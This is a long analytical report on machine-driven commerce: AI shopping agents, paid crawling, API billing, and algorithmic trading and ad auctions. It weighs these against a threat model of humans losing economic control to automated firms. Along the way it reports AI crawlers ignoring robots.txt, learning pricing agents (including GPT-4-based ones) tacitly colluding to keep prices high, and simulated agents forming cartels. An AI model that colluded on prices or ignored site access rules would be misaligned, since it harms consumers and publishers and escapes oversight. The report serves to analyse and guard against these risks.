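- Among 501 Australians in a Salesforce survey, 78% trusted the AI recommendations they received and 37% had tried a personal agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*.

The surveys asked different people different questions, so the exact gaps don't mean much. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, described the same divide in September, saying that consumers use AI to shop but aren't yet handing agents control of payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

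However, distrust can't fully explain the low volume. If 23% of adults trust AI with transactions and agents handle well under 1% of transactions, most of the people who are willing either haven't tried it or rarely use it. Stores closed to agents, failed checkouts and people not knowing about the products could account for some of that. Many people may also like shopping. A marketing director quoted by Landymore argued that agents can solve shopping, but that shopping isn't really a problem.

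### A three-month-old product

The total was disappointing, but Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, reasonably called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and said that the consumers who use it seem to like it and come back. Muse, the agent with the most orders, had existed for about ten weeks.

Stripe's Black Friday data, as reported by Faisal, partly supports this. Compared with the previous Friday, the number of shoppers using agents rose 49%, their purchases rose 71% and their spending rose 95%. These shoppers therefore made about 15% more purchases each on average, and their average purchase was about 14% larger. People who shop without agents also buy more on Black Friday, so some of the increase is seasonal.

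One in three of these shoppers had never used an agent before. Black Friday had 149 agent shoppers for every 100 on the previous Friday, and about 50 of the 149 were new, so first-time users can account for the whole increase. The other 99 might be mostly the same people as a week earlier, which would be excellent retention, or a changing subset of a much larger group that tried an agent once in the autumn. Stripe could settle this by publishing how many of September's first-time users bought through an agent again in October and November.

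As optimists argue, a share of 0.05% doesn't rule out a much larger one later. Forter's agent orders grew sixteenfold in 90 days, and two more periods like that would raise the share to about 13%. That is unlikely, because the 90 days included both Muse's launch and the start of the holiday season, which won't recur in the spring. January to March 2027 will be a better guide, because the holiday sales will be over and Muse will no longer be new. If agent orders stay at their November level through those months, shoppers have probably made a habit of buying through agents.

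### How much of this is trade between agents

Almost none of these purchases meet the strict test for trade between agents. A typical Muse order fails on at least two counts, because a person approved the payment and the seller was a web page with a posted price. In eMarketer's account of Stripe's annual letter, AI shopping at the start of 2026 did two things for customers: it filled in web forms and let them describe what they wanted instead of searching by keyword. By autumn, agents could do more, but they still mostly used stores built for people.

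Walmart comes closest to having an agent on each side. According to PYMNTS, when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's assistant Gemini, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket. The two agents have different owners, and both run on language models. But Sparky has little to decide if Walmart sets the price and the shopper confirms the order. The purchase would pass the strict test only if Walmart let Sparky offer discounts and Google let Gemini haggle under a standing mandate.

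Many brands also have shopping agents on their own sites, and Salesforce expected shoppers who used them to spend 8% more per order. In its early data, sales at these brands grew seven times as fast as at brands without such agents. Later results in The Agile Brand Guide put the difference in growth at 69%, though brands that can afford new software may have been growing faster anyway. These agents sell to human customers, so their sales aren't trade between agents either.

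Consumer purchases also don't increase closure. A household that buys a television through Muse isn't an automated company, and the television is for a person to watch. Closure would not change even if agents placed half of all retail orders. Alexander expected to find human customers at the end of the chain, and in November 2026 they were still there, approving each total with a fingerprint.

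## Paid access to web content and data for machines

Most of the software that visits websites is there to read pages rather than buy things, either to train AI models or to answer somebody's question. Until recently, it nearly always read them for free. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published figures showing that automated programs made 57.4% of requests for web content (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*). Advertising pays for much of the web, and Prince complains that "bots don't click on ads." Several companies now want to charge the bots instead, which could turn a huge amount of machine traffic into machine payments if it works.

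### How pay-per-crawl works

Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, which puts the company in a good position to collect a toll. Its Pay Per Crawl service, launched in July 2025, lets a site owner admit a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) for free, charge it, or block it. A paid visit goes like this, according to Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*:

1. The crawler's operator opens a Cloudflare account, verifies the crawler and connects the account to Stripe.
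2. The crawler requests a page and signs the request cryptographically, which proves who operates it.
3. Cloudflare answers on the site's behalf. If the owner charges for access, the answer is a 402 reply with a price, such as one cent. A blocked crawler gets a refusal.
4. The crawler repeats the request and states that it will pay exactly one cent.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page, along with a note of the amount charged.
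6. Cloudflare bills the operator and pays the site owner.

A crawler can skip the first exchange by naming a maximum price at the start. If it offers up to five cents and the page costs one, it pays one cent. Cloudflare (2025) later gave verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge, so crawlers no longer have to find these sites by trial and error.

Cloudflare is the "merchant of record", meaning that it is legally the seller, and it combines many small charges into one bill. Combining them is necessary at these prices. The minimum charge is $0.001 a page, according to Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, which is less than the typical network fee for a single x402 payment. (Godberry Studios puts the minimum at one cent, so Cloudflare may have lowered it.)

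Agents decide very little in this process. The operator sets the maximum price in advance, the site posts its price, and the crawler is usually an ordinary program working through a list of pages. Under the five questions used earlier, most paid crawls would be excluded from the count for the same reasons as the scheduled script that buys weather data every hour.

### A billion price quotes a day

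Cloudflare's network sends more than a billion 402 replies a day, according to Godberry Studios. If every one led to a payment at the minimum price, site owners would collect $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, before Cloudflare took its share.

The real amount is certainly far lower, but nobody outside Cloudflare can say by how much, because the company hasn't published how many replies lead to payment, what publishers earn, which crawlers pay or what share it keeps. According to WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026), the service was still in closed beta in December 2026, so most site owners couldn't use it without an invitation.

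Many of the 402 replies may not be offers to sell. Cloudflare's *Enhanced crawler insights and custom 402 responses* (2025) announced that customers on paid plans could send code 402 to crawlers they only wanted to block. According to inblog's *Pay Per Crawl*, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow found that many crawlers stopped trying after they received a 402, so the reply had the effect of a refusal.

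If 1% of the billion daily replies led to payment at the minimum price, the annual total would be $3.65 million. The 1% is only an illustration, and crawlers would probably fetch fewer pages if they had to pay, so multiplying today's free traffic by a price exaggerates the market. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter*, written for Cloudflare, that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. No sensible buyer would keep paying for those.

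Agents can at least make such purchases. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, Mohanadasan (2026) used x402 to charge one cent for a page and watched Claude pay it. But the seller arranged the test, so it doesn't show that anyone else would have paid.

### Charging for use, and the other marketplaces

One weakness of charging by the page is that an AI company can fetch a page once, store it and use the copy in thousands of answers. If the page costs one cent and appears in 10,000 answers, the publisher earns a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", and Cloudflare has begun to experiment with Pay Per Use. Under one version, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results.

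Pay Per Use should match payment to value better than Pay Per Crawl does, but its payments are harder to check. According to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026), it pays for the uses that buyers report. A publisher can check every Pay Per Crawl charge against its own server logs, but it can't see how an answer engine uses its content.

The main alternatives also differ in what they charge for:

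| System | What triggers payment | Who sets the terms | Who counts the uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Each page fetched | Site owner | Cloudflare, and the site can check |
| Pay Per Use | Use in a result or answer | AI company, and sites opt in | The buyer |
| TollBit | Each page fetched, or a license for use in answers | Publisher | TollBit |
| Really Simple Licensing | Whatever the license specifies | Publisher, or a collective acting for many | Depends on the license |
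| Microsoft's marketplace | Use in an AI product | Publisher | Microsoft |
| Negotiated deal | The contract | Both sides | Depends on the contract |

TollBit sends bots that reach a participating site to a paywall, where their operators can buy access. Visits to the paywall rose by around 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*. Like a 402 reply, a visit shows that a bot was given a price, not that its operator paid it. The increase came as more sites turned bots away.

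Really Simple Licensing (RSL), introduced in 2025, is a standard for stating the terms on which bots may use a site's content. A site links to a machine-readable license from its robots.txt file, where websites have long listed the pages that bots may visit. The license can allow free use with attribution, or require a subscription or a payment for each crawl or for each answer that uses the content. A collective can negotiate for many publishers at once, much as music-rights organizations do for songwriters. RSL doesn't block bots, so a publisher still needs a company such as Cloudflare to keep out those that ignore the license.

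Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is closer to an ordinary licensing business. Publishers set their terms, AI companies choose content for particular uses, and Microsoft promises usage reports and payment based on "delivered value". According to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*, early participants included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Hearst Magazines, and Microsoft tested the marketplace with its own assistant, Copilot.

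### Bots that ignore the rules

A robots.txt file asks bots to stay off certain pages but can't block them. TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate of 3.3%. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question reached pages that European sites had put off limits, according to PPC Land. The two percentages don't show a trend, because the second covers only one type of bot in one region.

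Some of this is deliberate policy. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT's page fetcher because each visit responds to a user's question. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file.

Cloudflare's fee is harder to ignore, because the company blocks crawlers that don't pay. But Digiday reports that many scrapers look just like human visitors to a website, and the operator of a scraper that gets in free this way has little reason to identify it and pay. The price a publisher can charge therefore depends partly on how well Cloudflare or TollBit can detect these scrapers.

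Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and the loss also appeared in data on human browsing. This is evidence of the pressure in Critch's story, and probably better evidence than Amazon's experience with shopping agents. However, it only shows pressure to let machines access content, not pressure to remove people from the publisher's own business.

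### Training crawls and pages fetched during a task

A training crawler copies pages in bulk so that a company can build a model. A page fetcher loads one page because an assistant or agent needs it at that moment. A publisher might sell to both, but only the page fetcher's purchase can be part of an agent's task.

Training seems to account for more of the traffic. Rijo reports Cloudflare figures of 50.6% of all traffic for training crawlers and 10.7% for search bots. These can't both be shares of all traffic, because together they exceed the 57.4% for all automated programs. They are more likely shares of AI crawling alone, which would fit the 52% for training in June 2026 reported in *Cloudflare、「Monetization Gateway」を発表 x402でAIエージェント課金を拡張* (久遠, 2026).

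The balance may be moving towards page fetching. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* cites TollBit data showing that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for answers rose by around 33%. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company, put training at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic but shrinking as a share. The company also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, from what must have been a very small base. However, 久遠 describes the training share as rising, so the direction isn't settled.

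Even when an agent fetches a page during a task, it may not have chosen to buy it. When someone asks a chatbot about a news story, the model may pick the page, but the AI company decides whether the chatbot can pay and how much. Cloudflare now treats "Agent" as a separate category from "Search" and "Training". Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked agents and training crawlers by default on pages with ads, for sites new to its network. Publishers could soon charge agents and training crawlers differently, and Cloudflare could publish separate totals for them. Separate totals would be far more useful for assessing how much agents buy than the combined count of 402 replies.

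### One contract against billions of page views

The large sums in this field come from contracts that people negotiate. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. At an average of $50 million a year, about five months of that deal equals all the x402 payments that Visa and Artemis counted after filtering, over the protocol's entire history.

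To earn $50 million a year from Pay Per Crawl at the minimum price of a tenth of a cent per fetch, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches, or 137 million a day. That equals about one-seventh of the HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") replies that Cloudflare's network reportedly sends each day. At one cent per fetch, the publisher would need almost 14 million paid fetches a day.

By June 2026, publishers and AI companies had signed more than 50 such deals, according to 久遠. Rijo notes that most of the money goes to the largest publishers. Small sites can't realistically expect a contract like News Corp's. Pay-per-crawl could be worthwhile for them even if total payments stay small, but a million paid fetches at the minimum price would bring in only $1,000, and few small sites get that many visits from paying crawlers.

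These contracts let machines use the content, but people agree on the price and can refuse to renew, so they aren't trade between agents. They also probably leave less content for machines to pay for automatically, because the AI companies with the most money already license some of the content they value most.

Prince hopes that AI companies will eventually pay publishers much as Spotify pays musicians. People would pay for AI subscriptions, and the companies would pass on part of the money according to use. Machines would make these payments with money from human subscribers.

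### Cloudflare's tool for charging agents

On September 30, 2026, Cloudflare opened a closed beta of its Monetization Gateway, which lets sellers charge any program for web pages, data, API requests or the use of software tools. Buyers pay in USDC through x402, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The beta is limited to eligible buyers and sellers in the US, and Cloudflare plans a wide release by early 2027. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar charge per request, also in stablecoins.

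Sellers write rules for what costs money. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, gives the examples of one cent for each request to part of an API and up to $2 for generating an image, depending on how much computing it takes. The buyer doesn't need an account because payment gives it access.

The first sellers include the investor social network Stocktwits, Ceramic.ai, and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, which sells access to AI models, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026). AI Gateway matters most for tracking x402 because companies already buy an enormous amount of model output by other means. If even a few large customers switched to AI Gateway, x402's totals could multiply without any new purchases. The number of 402 replies could also jump, because sellers will be able to send a price to every program that currently gets an "unauthorized"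 error, whether or not it can pay.

### APIs billed by account

Software usually buys computing, data or model output through an account that a person opens with the supplier. The person accepts the supplier's terms, adds a payment method and creates a key, which is a long password for programs. The software sends the key with each request. The supplier counts what the software uses and charges the account, often once a month.

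Suppose a model costs $3 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $15 for every million it writes. If the newsletter agent from earlier sections has the model read 200,000 tokens and write 10,000 for one job, that job costs 75 cents. After 900 jobs, the bill is $675. The agent decided when to use the model, perhaps thousands of times, and none of these purchases appear on a public ledger.

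Agents rarely open these accounts themselves. Cloudflare reports that they struggle to register because they have no stable identity or way to pay, and that they often hand the job back to a human. A person therefore usually chooses the supplier, even if nobody looks at the individual requests afterwards.

This market is far larger than x402. Amazon reported about $129 billion in AWS sales for 2025. At that rate, AWS takes in x402's filtered total of $19 million in about 80 minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company's API business had added more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in one month. That increase alone is over $80 million a month, compared with roughly $1 million a month for x402.

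Nobody knows what share of this spending comes from agents. AWS's sales include storage for family photos and servers for ordinary websites, and a model API serves simple chatbots and scheduled scripts as well as agents. Buyers often can't tell either. Cloudflare describes companies whose engineers all share one key, so nobody can explain the bill. But even a small share would matter. If agents had made the purchasing decisions for 0.1% of AWS's 2025 sales, those purchases would total $129 million, more than twice the $52.7 million that Hodge counted in x402 payments before filtering.

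### Trade or a utility bill?

Paying for metered use of an API is more like paying a household electricity bill than like trade between agents. A thermostat controls when the heating runs, which affects the bill, but we wouldn't call it a trader in electricity because it doesn't choose the power company or negotiate the rate. An agent that uses a model through its owner's account is in much the same position, although its decisions about how much to use are far more complicated.

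The comparison is weaker when an agent can choose between suppliers. Some companies give their software access to several models, and an agent might send easy work to a cheap one and difficult work to an expensive one. If the agent makes that choice itself rather than following a fixed rule, it is making a purchasing decision under a standing mandate. This would count as a near case, since the sellers still post their prices.

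So these bills add nothing to the strict count today, but they could matter a lot for closure, which depends on who supplies an automated company, not how it pays. Suppose an agent-run business spends $900 of its $1,000 monthly budget on cloud servers and AI models. While people run those suppliers, the $900 adds nothing to closure. If the suppliers became automated companies, the same $900 would bring closure to 90%, with no change in accounts, prices or invoices. Anyone tracking only new payment systems would miss the change, because it would happen inside the suppliers.

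## Financial trading and advertising auctions as existing machine-run markets

Programs were trading with each other, without a person approving each deal, long before language models could make purchases. The programs that trade on stock exchanges and in auctions for web ads handle far more money than AI agents ever have. Many of their deals fail the strict test only because the programs aren't language-model agents. If fast, unapproved trade between machines were enough to take an economy out of human control, it should have happened in these markets first.

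### How an electronic market maker works

A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell the same share, and earns the small gap between its two prices. Its offers sit in an order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain that one large futures market fills the best-priced orders first and, when prices are equal, the earliest. A trader can therefore earn more by placing an order a fraction of a second before others do.

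The main danger for a market maker is holding a lot of shares when the price falls. It limits this by lowering both of its prices when it holds too much. Avellaneda and Stoikov published a standard model of this in 2008, listed in Compendium's *Market Microstructure and High-Frequency Trading*. The program centers its two prices on

*r* = *s* − *q*γσ²(*T* − *t*)

where *s* is the market price, *q* is the number of shares held, γ is the firm's dislike of risk, σ² measures how much the price varies, and *T* − *t* is the time left until the firm wants to hold nothing. Suppose γσ²(*T* − *t*) comes to a thousandth of a cent and stays there:

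1. The market price is $50.00. The program holds nothing, so it offers to buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01.
2. Somebody sells it 1,000 shares at $49.99.
3. The center falls by one cent. The program now offers to buy at $49.98 and sell at $50.00, which discourages sellers and attracts buyers.
4. A buyer takes the 1,000 shares at $50.00. The program has made $10 and holds nothing again.

People choose the shares, the risk setting and the limits. The program makes every trade.

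Slower traders lose money to faster ones, and people trading by hand are too slow to compete on speed. If news lifts the fair price to $50.05, a market maker that is slow to withdraw its $50.01 offer loses four cents a share to the first trader to accept it. Consistent with this, Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next.

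### How much trading is automated

US share trading averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). The New York Stock Exchange has handled more than a trillion messages on three days so far, Basar (2026) reports in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*. A message can be a new order, a change or a cancellation, so most messages never become trades.

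The proportion of trading done by algorithms is harder to establish. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* gives 60% to 73% for US shares, 40% to 50% for European shares and over 70% for futures, but these are second-hand estimates from 2022 with no clear origin. India has better data because its National Stock Exchange publishes it. Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India* reports that algorithms made 57% of share trades there in April 2025 and 69% of share derivative trades.

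If the 60% figure is right for the US, algorithms there trade about $660 billion a day. At that rate, they trade $52.7 million, the total Hodge counted in x402's whole history, in about two seconds.

Most of that money would still fail a stricter test. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that EU law calls a trade algorithmic if a program sets any feature of the order beyond where to send it, even if a person intervenes. But a fund manager who decides to buy a million shares and lets software split the order into small pieces has made the important choice. An algorithm may also be on only one side of a trade. If algorithms place 60% of the buying and 60% of the selling, and buyers and sellers are matched at random, algorithms are on both sides of only 36% of trades.

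The choice of unit matters as much here as it does for x402. An older study by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, attributed about 60% of orders in European shares to high-frequency traders but only 22% of the value, according to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*.

The speed advantage does seem to displace human traders. Firms with servers inside the Indian exchange's data center made a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to the running figure in TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026*. In Tokyo, fund managers complain about the dominance of high-frequency firms (Global Trading, *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT*). Human dealers' share of Indian turnover fell from more than 60% about a decade ago to 25.1% in the year to March 2026 (Mampatta, 2026, *On the way out?*), but part of that decline came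 from people replacing other people, since many of the dealers' customers now trade for themselves on a phone.

### One advertising auction

Real-time bidding, which dates from around 2009, sells each advertising space separately while the page loads. Suppose someone opens a recipe page with one empty space. The amounts are fictional, but the sequence is typical:

1. **Page load:** Code on the page asks an advertising exchange for an ad.
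2. **Bid request:** Within a few milliseconds, the exchange sends a description of the opportunity to dozens of buying platforms. It usually includes the page's address, the size of the space, the type of device, a rough location and an identifier for the reader.
3. **Bids:** Each platform's program estimates how likely this reader is to click. If a shoe company values a click at $2 and the chance is 0.2%, showing the ad is worth 0.4 cents. The program bids 0.35 cents, hoping to win for less than that.
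4. **Selection:** The exchange ignores bids that arrive after the deadline, often about a tenth of a second, and picks the highest. In the format that most exchanges now use, the winner pays what it bid.
5. **Display:** The shoe ad appears before the reader has finished the first line.
6. **Payment:** Weeks later, the shoe company pays its platform's invoice. The platform pays the exchange, and the exchange pays the recipe site, each after taking a cut.

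The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that ad exchanges send out bid requests about 294 billion times a day for people in the US and 197 billion times a day for people in Europe. At that combined rate, the number of requests would match x402's 138.5 million payments on Base in about 24 seconds. If only one request in a hundred led to a sale, the number of sales would match x402's total in about 40 minutes. The Interactive Advertising Bureau and PwC put US revenue from automated ad sales at about $135 billion for 2024, which includes some sales at prices agreed in advance.

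This market is also an example of machine trade that the people paying for it can't follow. In 2020, PwC traced the spending of 15 large advertisers for ISBA, the British advertisers' association. Publishers received 51% of the money, known fees explained most of the rest, and PwC couldn't trace the other 15%. When PwC repeated the study a few years later, the unexplained share was about 3%. Better record-keeping by the companies involved probably explains much of the drop, so the problem had more to do with bad data than with anything inherent in machine trade.

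### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, begins its account with a sale by one fund company. At 2:32 p.m., the company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

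That rule works when volume comes from real buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, but they don't keep large positions, so they soon sold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the worst 14 seconds, when these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, but the selling program counted those trades as demand and sold faster.

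The market could absorb much less selling than would be expected from its trading volume. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, compared with the 75,000 for sale. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

Then the exchange's computer halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares kept falling for longer, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were close to normal. The exchanges later cancelled those extreme trades, which they could do because US share trades then took three days to settle, whereas an x402 payment leaves no such period for cancellation.

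None of the programs malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The selling program did what its owner asked, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The damage came from how the programs interacted. (That is an "agent-agnostic" process in Critch's sense, at least for half an hour.)

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

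Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all US share trading, nearly destroyed itself with an installation error on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs it:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
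2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code used the same signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. On August 1, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the originals.
4. Knight's staff searched for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started doing the same thing.

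Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did over half of all the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

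Knight's staff could have stopped this at any time by disconnecting the system, but they didn't know which system was at fault. An internal program had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

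### Circuit breakers, pre-trade limits and kill switches

Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. One of them caused the five-second pause in 2010. The exchange's system triggers it if filling waiting orders would move the E-mini's price more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders but can't trade. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each day.

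The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that afternoon because the fall was just short of the 10% threshold, according to the regulators' finding quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Exchanges now halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. Soon after the crash, individual shares got their own breaker, which halted trading for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010)). Price bands later replaced it. They block trades at prices too far from the recent average, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band.

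**Pre-trade limits** check an order before it reaches the exchange. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside a sensible range of price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight was already subject to this rule when it failed, and its certificate was defective, which shows that having a rule doesn't guarantee working controls.

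**Kill switches** cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group but none for the router that failed.

All of these controls let machines trade quickly most of the time and bring people back when something looks wrong. They also work when traders compete, which matters for Critch's argument that competition keeps companies from slowing down. A trader gains nothing by ignoring a pause because the exchange has stopped everyone at once. But national regulators had diverged in how they supervised pre-trade controls, testing and governance, so ESMA (2026) issued guidance to them in February 2026. Japan has required high-speed traders to register since 2018, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2026), so its regulator can at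 least identify them.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Circuit breakers can't catch a price that is steady and too high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing companies whose programs set prices and learned by trial and error. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate, and remembered only the last round's prices. Each kept a table of how profitable every price had been in every situation, and updated the relevant entry after each round:

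*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here *s* is the set of prices from the last round, *p* is the program's new price, and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the best value the program expects from the next round, discounted by δ. α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as the share of the possible gain from collusion that the programs captured:

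Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competition would yield a profit of 20, a monopoly would yield 30 and the programs earn 28, Δ is 80%. In most of the results, Δ was between 70% and 90%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. Without being told to, the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is what makes a cartel stable.

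The usual objection is that they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and no real company would lose money for that long while its software experimented. A company could train the software in a simulation first, but its rivals might behave differently in the real market.

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* reports that margins rose by about 9% on average at stations with competitors and didn't rise at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For a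 station that keeps 8 cents on a liter, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents.

Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped a lone adopter or a local monopoly as well. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on guesses about who adopted the programs.

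US antitrust law has a gap here because it prohibits agreements to fix prices, and these programs made no agreement. The agents that formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations did leave emails that could be evidence of one.

### What these markets do to the test

Several of the seven claims drawn from Critch's story were true of these markets years before anyone gave an agent a wallet:

| Claim | Share trading | Advertising auctions |
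|---|---|---|
| Machines prefer machines | Speed favors them, but orders are anonymous, so a program can't pick its partner | Only machines can bid |
| No sign-off on each deal | Yes, for high-frequency trading | Yes |
| Growing closure | No | No |
| Physical production | No | No |
| Too fast for people | Yes | Yes |
| Unreadable records | To traders at the time, but not to regulators later | Partly, and improving |
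| Nobody can stop it | No, exchanges stop it routinely | No |

Enormous volume, high speed and trades made without human approval fit both an ordinary stock exchange and a production web, so they are only weak evidence for either. For decades, people have owned the stock trading firms, kept the profits, borne the losses, and sued or fined each other over the failures.

The hot-potato trading also shows how closure can be overstated. For 14 seconds, high-frequency firms bought mostly from each other. Counting those purchases as inputs would have made closure look very high, although the firms neither used up what they bought nor made anything from it. A measure of closure should exclude anything a company buys only to resell and count what it uses up, such as electricity, servers and staff time.

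However, the reassurance depends on how these markets are built. Every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, which can pause trading. Regulators could reconstruct the crash because that exchange recorded which account made each trade, to the second. Even with those records, they took almost five months to explain half an hour of trading. x402's facilitators could perhaps fill the same role as the exchange, but they would lack its records of who is trading.

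The markets also support part of Critch's story, because people have lost control of them in real but limited ways. Competition excluded people from the fastest trading, and nobody has brought them back. Participants can't tell what is happening while it happens, and programs can hurt customers without malfunctioning or breaking the law.

### What language models add

Companies have only recently begun to let language models trade, and the public evidence comes mostly from experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira put models in a simulated share market with written instructions to act as, say, a value investor or a market maker. The models followed their instructions whether or not this made money, and the market produced bubbles much like real ones. Lopez-Lira warned that agents running on the same model might all react the same way to the same news. Unlike such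 agents, the trading programs in 2010 were written separately by different firms.

In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human approval. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up roughly 22%, DeepSeek's model had a small gain, and the other four had lost money, with GPT-5 down more than 60%. The results mostly reflect luck, because this was a single short contest in a volatile market, and all six models are now old.

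Language models may also learn to keep prices high much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on GPT-4 did so within a few hundred rounds, which greatly weakens the objection to Calvano and colleagues. They also found that small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

The more important difference is what the software can buy. Knight's router could lose $460 million, but it could only trade shares. An agent with a broad mandate could at least try to hire a lawyer, rent a warehouse or persuade a supplier to extend credit. Closure could grow if the same buyer can purchase servers, transport and steel, but not if programs only trade shares or ad space with each other.

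Bargaining in words also makes the old controls harder to apply. A pre-trade limit compares numbers, so it can reject an order priced 10% away from the market or a thousand copies of the same order. But a supply contract may have a normal price and a ruinous clause about late delivery, which a price limit would not catch. A second agent reviewing the contract may share the first one's weaknesses, as in Project Vend, while human review limits the deal to the speed at which a person can read.

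## What transaction volume can and cannot show about human control

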